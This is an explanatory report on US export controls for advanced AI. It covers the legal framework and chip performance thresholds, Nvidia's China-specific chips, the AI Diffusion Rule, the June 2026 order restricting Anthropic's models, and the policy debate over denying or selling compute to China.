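# US Export Controls and the Protection of Advanced AI from Foreign Adversaries

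## What is an export control, and which parts of AI can it cover?

An export control is a legal rule that requires a government license to send items, software or technology to certain places or people, or for certain uses. Countries have long applied such rules to weapons, and the United States also applies them to civilian products with military uses. Its controls on AI chips and the machines that make them are aimed mainly at China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, the United States has widened these controls since October 2022, though not steadily.

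Congress and the agencies designed export controls around goods that cross a border and the technical knowledge needed to make them. AI chips fit that design well because they are physical goods, and officials can require a license for chips above a set speed. Access to a chatbot over the internet fits poorly, and lawyers disagree about whether it is an export at all.

### The statute, the agency and the rulebook

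The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which became law that August as part of the annual defense authorization act, governs exports of dual-use products, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that ECRA gives the Commerce Department its power over these products. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Cremean adds that the drafters deliberately kept ECRA broad so that the agency could apply it to emerging technologies.

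Congress also freed BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments before a rule takes effect, so BIS can change its chip policy immediately. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, eased the policy on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and took effect the day it appeared, January 15.

According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover nearly everything located in the United States, US-origin items anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made goods. Most of these items need no license for most destinations. For example, an office chair in Ohio is subject to the EAR, but its maker can ship it almost anywhere without a license.

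### When an export needs a license

Whether an exporter needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

BIS classifies items using the Commerce Control List, on which each entry has a number. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* explains the numbering. The first digit gives one of ten categories, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers. The letter gives the kind of item: A for equipment and components, B for the machines that produce or test them, C for materials, D for software, and E for technology. The remaining digits identify the entry. For example, 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, which are electronic components, and 3B001 covers many chipmaking machines, which are production equipment for electronics. An item that is subject to the EAR but has no entry is labeled EAR99. It can still need a license if the buyer or the intended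 use is forbidden.

The best-known control on buyers is the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license, which is usually refused. BIS can list an organization on the broad ground that its conduct is contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025) added 70 names in one day, 42 of them under China and 19 under Pakistan. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, BIS warned that it may list foreign companies that help others evade its AI chip controls.

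Whether a license requirement amounts to a ban depends largely on the license review policy, the standard officials use to judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, applicants should expect a refusal, while under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts. The January 2026 rule on the H200 kept the license requirement but moved direct exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because companies seldom apply for licenses they expect the government to refuse.

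BIS can also privately notify a single company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent such a letter to Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department directed the company to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all users. The public learned the letter's wording only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

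### What counts as an export

An export is ordinarily a shipment or electronic transmission out of the country. The legal definition in BIS's *Export* also includes releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this release, called a deemed export, as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under this rule, a chip designer in California who shows controlled design files to a colleague from China on a temporary work visa has exported them to China. According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, the rule does not apply to U.S. permanent residents or naturalized citizens.

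BIS's *Release* defines "release" as letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or passing on the technology or code in speech or writing. Object code, the machine-readable form in which programs run, does not count for deemed exports. A foreign employee may therefore use a program even when reading its source code would require a license.

US rules can also apply to goods made abroad, in two ways. The first depends on American content. A foreign product generally falls under the EAR when controlled US parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to one of a few destinations, such as Iran. For certain chipmaking machines bound for China, the threshold is zero, so a single US-origin chip of a listed kind brings the machine under the EAR unless an exemption applies.

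The other route is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. The rule matters for AI because the companies that design advanced chips mostly have them made in Taiwan. A chip made there with American tools can need a US license to be shipped to China. Morrison Foerster notes that the advanced computing version of the rule applies to goods bound for any country, and that BIS kept that scope in November 2026.

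### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Building one takes a long chain of inputs, which the table lists in the order a developer depends on them.

| Input | Its part in a frontier model | Physical item, technology or service? |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Print and etch circuits onto silicon | Physical item |
| Chips and high-bandwidth memory | Chips do the arithmetic; memory stacked beside them feeds them data quickly | Physical item |
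| Data centers | House, power and connect thousands of chips | Physical items inside; the computing power they rent out is a service |
| Model weights | The numbers a model learns in training; whoever holds them can run a copy | Technology, on the most likely reading |
| Know-how | Methods for designing chips and training models | Technology |
| People | Carry the know-how and add to it | Neither an item nor a technology; their work is a service |

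The EAR have categories for physical goods (BIS calls them commodities), for software, and for technology, which is roughly the information needed to develop, make or use a product. They have no general category for services, which causes most of the difficulty in applying them to AI.

Machines and chips are the easiest parts of AI to control because officials can count them and laboratories can measure them, which nobody can do with a training method in an engineer's head. The new policy on the H200, for example, requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter described.

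Data centers are harder. The chips inside are commodities, but a customer who rents computing power, or compute, never takes possession of one. BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, as Harvard Law Review points out, which left Chinese companies free to rent abroad chips that they could not buy. The November 2026 rule deals with this indirectly. BIS did not start to license the rental as such. It requires a license for the chips themselves when the exporter knows that a data center will use them to supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies and certain others. (The text of that rule has "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where earlier ones had "AI". An executive order changed the government's vocabulary, and the chips are the same.)

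Unlike chips, model weights are files that a thief or an employee can copy. According to Harvard Law Review, giving a foreign person access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the control list for the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private. BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally deleted the entry in November 2026. As of early December 2026, weights have no entry of their own on the list, so BIS can restrict a particular model only by other means, such as an "is informed" letter to its developer.

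Even so, open-weight and hosted models are hard to fit under the EAR. The regulations generally exclude published information and software, so on an ordinary reading they don't cover an open-weight model, which anyone can download. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the user receives only answers. The Anthropic letter raised the question of whether those answers amount to an export, and a lawsuit filed on June 23 put that question before a court.

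Know-how legally counts as technology, but the rules exclude published work, the results of fundamental research, and the contents of university catalog courses and open patents. Because AI researchers publish so much, the controls can apply only to what companies keep private, and only if it relates to something on the control list or to a forbidden use or user.

Export controls are less suited to people than to any other part of AI. The deemed export rule applies to the technology that a company shows a foreign employee, and it stops applying once that employee becomes a permanent resident. The EAR bar US persons from supporting some foreign projects, such as missile programs, but otherwise do not prevent a researcher from taking a job in Shanghai. The researcher would still need a license to take along any controlled technology.

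### Sanctions, import rules and investment limits

Other laws pursue similar goals in different ways. Sanctions, which the Treasury Department administers, target parties rather than products. They can freeze a company's assets or forbid nearly all dealings with it. Import rules keep foreign technology out of the United States. Limits on outbound investment restrict the flow of American money abroad, along with the expertise and contacts that come with it. Shalal (2026) reported in *US Treasury drops Venezuela from countries facing outbound US investment restrictions* that on October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed to ban US investment in AI in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, with exceptions such as publicly traded companies and deals under $50,000.

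### "Foreign adversary" and Country Group D:5

"Foreign adversary" is a common phrase in speeches about AI, but it also has a legal definition in the import rules. In eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries*, the online text of the regulation as of August 7, 2026, the Commerce Department names China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and "Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro". Maduro was still on the list seven months after US forces captured him. The department made these determinations solely for its reviews of information and communications technology that adversaries supply. CustomsMobile's *Purpose*, a copy of the opening section of the same rules, confirms that the reviews cover foreign technology acquired or used in transactions subject to them, not American exports.

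The chip controls rely on a different list, Country Group D:5, which contains the countries under a US arms embargo. Under BIS's *Country Groups*, the State Department's embargo list takes precedence if it differs from D:5. A country's membership therefore depends on US arms policy rather than its progress in AI. When the State Department lifted its embargo on Cambodia in November 2025, BIS (2026) removed Cambodia from D:5 the following February to match.

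China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are on both lists, so people often treat the two as one. Belarus, however, is in D:5 but is not a foreign adversary under the Commerce Department's definition. An exporter therefore needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a Belarusian company, while the import rules do not single out Belarusian suppliers.

Whether a chip export needs a license often depends on where the buyer is headquartered, not where the chips are shipped. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that exporters need a license to supply any company whose ultimate parent is based in a D:5 country or in Macau. The same requirement applies to a Chinese company's European subsidiary as to its parent in Beijing.

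## Why withhold AI from rival states, and who disagrees?

The case for keeping advanced AI from China and other rivals depends on four claims: that advanced AI makes a state stronger, that building it requires a great deal of compute, that the United States and its allies control the scarce inputs to compute, and that denial harms the rival more than it harms the United States. If any of these is false, the case for the policy is much weaker. Critics dispute all four. Some would instead sell American chips to China to keep it dependent on them.

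### From a limited lead to the largest possible one

On September 16, 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced that the United States would seek a larger lead over its rivals in certain key technologies. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he described the old policy as a "sliding scale" that required the country to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

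Under a sliding-scale policy, the United States could let China buy better chips every year, as long as American chips improved as fast. Once the aim is the largest possible lead, any improvement in China's chips counts as a loss, and officials have a reason to stop those chips from improving at all. In October 2022, three weeks after the speech, BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

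Sullivan presented controls as one part of a strategy that also included research spending, attracting foreign scientists and working with allies. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said the approach in the later Biden years had been to "compete like hell" while using diplomacy to keep the competition from turning into conflict.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, would have regulated access to chips across much of the world. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, the rule provoked a backlash from allies and partners, and President Trump then shifted the emphasis from restricting American AI to promoting it abroad.

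The Trump administration still supported denial, however. Its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released that July, called denying adversaries advanced compute a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security" and proposed selling American chips, models and software to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. BIS still pursues both aims. Its press release for the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), committed the agency to promoting American technology worldwide for legitimate commercial purposes while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security.

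### AI as a source of national power

American officials expect advanced AI to strengthen a rival's armed forces, intelligence services and economy. The White House's Action Plan says compute enables "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities". It also says AI is well suited to processing raw intelligence and will become more useful for both cyberattack and cyberdefense as models get better at writing code.

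The chip controls mostly affect commercial companies, so the argument also depends on a link between Chinese business and the Chinese military. Sullivan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that China has no meaningful separation between its military and civilian realms, so civilian breakthroughs flow directly into national security.

One objection is that the benefits of AI do not stay with whoever builds it first. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, compare AI to electricity. They expect national success to depend on how widely and safely a country uses AI, not on which laboratory crosses "an ill-defined finish line" first. They argue that competition and free models will spread the gains to everyone, so no country can keep those gains to itself by withholding the best model.

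That seems right about much of the economic gain, but less so about hacking. Someone who gets a powerful hacking model before defenders have fixed their systems can do a lot of damage, even if everyone has an equally good model a year later. Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that if such a model's safeguards failed, it could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems.

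Officials do not treat every use of compute as dangerous either. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers or posts for social media users, because they do not pose the same threat.

### Compute as the bottleneck

Controls on chips can restrict AI only if developers need many advanced chips. Boston Global Forum's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024) quotes Sullivan as saying at the National Defense University in October 2024 that advanced AI requires "large volumes of advanced chips" to develop and large amounts of power to run.

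Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are now at or near the frontier at a fraction of the cost, despite more than three years of tightening controls. They cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. They suspect the controls themselves helped Chinese companies by forcing them to find cheaper methods.

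The evidence is weaker than it looks. Chinese companies could rent American chips in foreign data centers until November 2026, and some obtained them illegally. The OpenRouter figures show which models developers use, and many choose a model because it is cheap. Compute also still matters when methods improve. A laboratory that learns to train the same model with a tenth of the chips can use the rest to train a better one, and the laboratory with more chips gains more from doing so.

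Still, if Chinese developers keep improving efficiency faster than the controls reduce their compute, the United States could have a large lead in chips but only a small one in models. Measurements of how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI are disputed.

### Control of the scarce inputs

The United States cannot cut off China's chip supply by itself. The White House wrote in the Action Plan that "America and its close allies hold near-monopolies" on many critical parts and processes in chipmaking. Several of the most important suppliers are Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese or South Korean, and their governments have their own interests in trade with China.

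Allies can undo a US control by "backfilling", or selling China what American companies no longer may. A White House plan therefore proposed persuading allies to adopt matching controls, and using the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs against any that backfilled. Defense One (2025) described the plan's call for a global AI alliance as somewhat surprising, given Trump's well-known aversion to multilateral alliances. The White House also admitted that the United States and its allies restricted the major chipmaking systems but left many of the component subsystems uncontrolled. A Chinese company might therefore buy the parts of a restricted machine separately.

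China has industrial advantages that US export controls cannot change, including control of scarce inputs of its own. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that it refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic products. It also leads in batteries, power generation and grid construction, and they expect it to account for about 45 percent of global manufacturing by 2030.

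None of these strengths gives China a substitute for an advanced chip, so a supporter of denial can accept all of these figures. But the strengths do make denial riskier, because China can answer chip controls by withholding rare earths, and its plentiful electricity would become more valuable if it overcame its chip shortage. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by two analysts at the research firm Rhodium Group, predicts that concern about Chinese retaliation will help keep the United States from committing fully to tight controls.

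### Who bears the cost

Sullivan cited Russia as evidence that export controls hurt their target. He said the United States and its partners had restricted technology exports so severely after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine that Russia had to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He concluded that controls could be "a new strategic asset" for hurting adversaries, as well as a way to prevent harm.

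Russia is a poor guide to China, though. Unlike Russia, China has a big chip industry and is a huge market for American chips, so a similar ban costs American companies more and gives China a better chance of replacing what it has lost.

Foreign customers may also lose trust in American suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed governments and companies everywhere that they could suddenly lose access to American AI. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and promoted it as available across borders. Sakana, a leading Japanese laboratory, advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

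Graylin and Rosenwasser describe these launches as responses to the order. The advertising may have been a response, but a developer cannot train such a model in a day. The launches are therefore better evidence that foreign companies saw a sales opportunity than that they changed what they build.

The order also shut out people inside the United States. More than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the country trained abroad, according to figures from the think tank MacroPolo cited by Graylin and Rosenwasser, and up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. A ban on access for foreign nationals can therefore lock many of a company's engineers out of its best models. Sullivan had called foreign talent an advantage that was "ours to lose".

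These are strong objections to the Anthropic order, which the Commerce Department soon reversed. They apply less well to chip controls, which fall mainly on companies from countries under an arms embargo. A bank in Tokyo or a hospital in Toronto can still buy the chips. But the backlash against the AI Diffusion Rule suggests that chip controls can also alienate friendly countries if they extend far enough.

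### Self-improving AI and the value of a short lead

In 2026, supporters of withholding AI from rival states put more weight on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group describes a spectrum from using AI to write code and make chips run more efficiently, which developers have done for years, to "full" self-improvement, in which models would build their successors without human help. Full self-improvement is not yet possible but may be close.

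A simple example shows why this could make a lead of a few months matter so much. Suppose that two laboratories progress at the same steady rate, with one six months behind, and that AI doubles a laboratory's speed once its models reach a certain level. The leader gets there first and works at double speed for six months before the follower arrives. The gap between their models grows from six months' worth of progress at the old rate to twelve, although the follower is still only six months behind on the calendar. Further doublings would widen the gap further.

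Rhodium says that Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls believe the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute and could lose that lead if it delays tightening the controls. They also believe the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too.

Huang and others see self-improvement as another normal step in AI development. If its effects arrive gradually, a rival has time to catch up by copying published methods or training on the leader's outputs, and a delay of a few months gives the leader much less of an advantage. Rhodium treats this as the fundamental question in the debate. Nobody can yet answer it from experience, because nobody has built a system capable of full self-improvement.

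### Licensing at home and denial abroad in Congress

Some members of Congress had already tried to combine restrictions on foreign rivals with regulation at home. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They announced a framework for an AI law on September 8, 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*.

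In the text, which Senator Blumenthal's office published, they proposed an independent body to license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", with GPT-4 as their example, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. A license would require a company to manage risks, test models before release, govern its data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules. The framework also covered legal liability, transparency and the protection of consumers and children.

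On national security, the senators wanted Congress to use export controls, sanctions and other legal restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced AI to "China, Russia, and other adversary nations". They proposed limits on models as well as hardware almost three years before the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's models. The limits would also apply to countries engaged in gross human rights violations, so a government friendly to the United States could lose access. The senators did not say how powerful a model or chip had to be before the limits applied, or how to treat a model that its developer had already published.

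The framework was an outline for a bill and had no legal force. Four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, published a narrower framework in April 2024. They limited it to extreme biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and they too proposed that developers of the most powerful models get a license before release. To guard against foreign misuse, they would have required companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware to vet their customers, especially foreign ones. BIS imposed a comparable duty on data centers and chip exporters in its November 2026 rule.

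### The case for selling to China

Huang argues for keeping China dependent on American technology instead of cutting it off. Chinese companies that buy American chips write their software for those chips, and moving it to another maker's chips takes time and money. Each sale also takes a customer away from Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which need the revenue and experience to improve. A ban hands those designers their home market. Rhodium Group describes the policy as a bet that China's dependence will give the United States strategic leverage. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, has also argued for competing with Huawei in China rather than leaving it the market.

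Nvidia stood to earn a great deal from this policy, and Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, stands to gain from tight controls. Neither company's interest makes its argument wrong. The argument for selling also does not depend on Huang running Nvidia, which he left in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) described his departure as costing the AI industry "its biggest champion".

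China's behavior weakens the argument that selling it chips would keep it dependent on American suppliers. After Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying the chip, even though it was better than any domestic chip they could get. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China is not racing to build the most capable AI regardless of its other goals. It also suggests that China's leaders see the danger in dependence and will accept worse chips to avoid it. Supporters of selling can reply that years of controls taught Beijing to distrust American suppliers. That may well be true, but looser licensing would not quickly restore that trust.

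Selling chips also gives Washington limited leverage, because chips already sold keep working and it can threaten only future supplies. With rented compute, the provider can cut off access at any time. Rhodium explored a version of the selling strategy based on this idea, in which Chinese companies rent American compute remotely through the large US cloud companies. It compared that approach with strict enforcement, which would also end H200 sales to China. The table gives its estimates of how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030.

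| US policy | If China's own chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Supply compute through US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given level of Chinese chip production, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. But Huang claims that the controls themselves speed up Chinese production. If he is right, the fair comparison is between strict controls with fast Chinese growth and open supply with slow growth, and both end at a ratio of five. His case depends on how much US policy affects the growth of China's chip industry. Beijing's response to the H200 suggests that it will build that industry as fast as it can whatever Washington does. If so, selling chips gives up part of the US lead for little in return.

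Rhodium also found that either policy requires the United States to stop chip smuggling and unregulated rental. A Chinese company that can get American compute in these ways has no reason to accept US terms.

### The American AI Exports Program

The idea that sales create dependence is much less controversial when the buyer is not China. In the Action Plan, the White House warned that failing to meet foreign demand for AI would be "an unforced error" and would send other countries to America's rivals. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), directing the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from US adversaries.

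The program promotes packages that groups of companies, or consortia, put together in advance. A package has to cover five layers:

- chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
- systems for preparing and labeling data
- AI models
- security for those models
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

Salesforce's consortium, for example, combines the company's cloud platform, data tools from Informatica, models from Salesforce and other developers, and a system for running AI agents, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026).

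The Commerce Department set the rules for consortia in April 2026, in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). An American company must lead each consortium, and officials presume that the hardware qualifies if US content makes up at least 51 percent of its value. Companies from countries of concern cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners, and a consortium cannot use a Chinese open-weight model. In exceptional cases a foreign company may provide the main hardware or the models, but only in a package for its own country.

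US diplomats offer the chosen packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". A consortium may also get referrals for federal loans, loan guarantees or insurance, and priority in export license reviews, but the department does not promise it a license, financing or a customer. The program therefore does not relax the export controls.

Companies submitted 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On November 16 the Commerce Department named 33 consortia to the program, now called the American SI Exports Program. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft and IBM, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). A second route opened on November 30 for companies that jointly pursue a particular foreign deal, and they need to supply only the layers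 the buyer wants.

The government has also been making large deals directly with partner countries. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) reports an agreement in November to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars.

It is too early to tell whether the AI Exports Program will lead to sales that would not have happened anyway. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the administration to use it as a tool of economic statecraft rather than approve deals that companies would have pursued regardless. Microsoft and IBM already had customers around the world, so the number of consortia, or even contracts, won't show whether the program added sales. To do that, it would have to win customers who might otherwise have chosen a Chinese supplier.

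The government's own controls may make those customers harder to win. In a June 2026 Axios article, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, former Trump adviser Dean Ball said the order against Anthropic showed the program's strategy was "no longer relevant" to decision-makers. The White House defended the order as part of balancing innovation with national security. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, thought it might be a one-off but advised companies to plan for losing a layer of their package without warning. The 78 applications suggest that the order did not scare off many American sellers, but they aren't evidence about foreign buyers, who would be the ones to lose access.

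## Which AI chips may be sold to China?

American rules divide AI chips into three groups by performance. The slowest chips can generally be sold to ordinary civilian buyers in China without a license. Nvidia's H200 and some chips of similar or lower speed need a license, and officials review applications case by case. License applications for faster chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell line, face a presumption of denial.

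BIS has changed these limits several times since 2022, often because Nvidia had designed a new chip to fall just below them. By late 2026, though, Beijing was restricting imports of Nvidia's H200, and in November Nvidia stopped shipping the chip. These decisions did more than US licensing to keep H200s out of China.

### How the law measures a chip

BIS's main measure of a chip is its total processing performance (TPP). AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, which engineers call a multiply-accumulate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprinted entry 3A090 of the control list, gives the formula:

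TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. A chip's TPP is therefore the speed on its datasheet multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Many chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so their TPP is about the same at either length.

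The H200, for example, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in its data. BIS ignores that figure.)

The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. BIS added it in 2023 because a buyer could otherwise link several small chips, each below the TPP threshold, and get the power of one large chip.

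Entry 3A090 uses both measures to define two groups of chips. A chip belongs to a group if it meets the criteria in either of that group's rows.

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

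These are the thresholds as BIS published them in February 2025, and its January 2026 rule on the H200 still uses the same definition of TPP. The strictest controls apply to chips in 3A090.a. Under the February 2025 text, exporters of data-center chips in 3A090.b can use a license exception that allows them to notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a license. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt altogether if their makers neither design nor market them for data centers, so most gaming chips are exempt.

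The thresholds also apply to chips that Chinese companies design and order from foreign factories. A factory can't easily check what a customer's chip will be able to do, so in January 2025 BIS told chipmakers to presume that any advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a. An approved designer can rebut the presumption by vouching for the chip's performance. The factory can also rebut it by packaging the chip outside China and attesting that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, a number it can estimate from the chip's size. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

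Designers based in Taiwan and many friendly countries can vouch for their chips for now, but must apply for approval to keep doing so. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended their deadline to December 31.

### How Nvidia designed chips around the first two rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted AI chips by performance in October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cited as a reason China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology also serves the armed forces. A chip needed a license if its speed in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

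Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 for China. It calculated as fast as the A100, but Nvidia had slowed its links to other chips to 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no license. Slower links matter in training because developers split a large model across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, but engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data.

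BIS closed this gap a year later. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old criteria with the two groups in the table above, and link speed no longer mattered. The A800's score of 4,992 put it in 3A090.a. Its performance density of about 6.0 (4,992 divided by an area of 826 square millimeters) would also have put it there.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which 3A090.b begins. The chip measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.9, also below the 3.2 that would have put it in 3A090.b.

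The table compares the four chips using Nvidia's published specifications. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read data from its own memory.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB version) | 4,992 | 6.0 | about 2,000 |
| A800 (80 GB version) | 4,992 | 6.0 | about 2,000 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 4,800 |

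The H20 scores low on the measures BIS had chosen, but its memory is twice as fast as the A100's, which makes it well suited to running a finished model. To produce each new word of a chatbot's answer, the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. TPP measures calculating speed, so it is a good guide to how useful a chip is for training but a weaker guide to how useful it is for serving customers.

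### The AI Diffusion Rule's country tiers

Chinese companies could also get restricted chips through other countries, and the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 partly to prevent this. The rule required a license to send 3A090.a chips to any country and then set different terms for three groups of countries:

- **Allies.** Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits.
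- **Arms-embargoed countries.** China, the rest of Country Group D:5, and Macau remained under a presumption of denial.
- **Everyone else.** Countries such as India, Poland and Switzerland could buy chips up to a national cap.

BIS set the cap at 790 million TPP per country through 2027. That was enough for roughly 50,000 H200s, at about 15,800 TPP each. Orders did not count toward the cap if the buyer stayed below 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 chips.

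Large cloud companies from the United States and its closest partners could apply for a trusted status that exempted them from the national caps. In exchange, they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. The rule would have influenced where the industry built data centers as well as who could buy from it.

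Exporters never had to comply with most of this. Compliance would generally have begun on May 15, 2025, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, but BIS announced on May 13 that it would not enforce the rule. According to CustomsMobile, parts of the rule were still in the regulations in August 2026, including instructions for exporters applying for countries "subject to a per-country TPP allocation."

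The caps could have made smuggling and overseas rental harder, because a country limited to 50,000 chips would have fewer to divert or rent out. But they also applied to many customers with no connection to China, who might have turned to Chinese suppliers instead.

### The H20 ban and the share of revenue

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, so officials had evidently noticed that TPP measures neither. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and materials it could no longer use.

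The ban lasted about three months. In July the administration told Nvidia it would grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, accepted the same terms for a similar chip.

The payment was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA forbids the government from charging license application fees. Officials could call the payment voluntary, but Nvidia had little choice if it wanted to sell the chip.

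The 15 percent payment also did nothing about the security problem. If H20s would strengthen China's military, they would do so whether or not Nvidia paid. The payment makes more sense if officials had already concluded that the chip was safe to sell, but it is then hard to see why they banned it in April.

In the end there was little revenue to share. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

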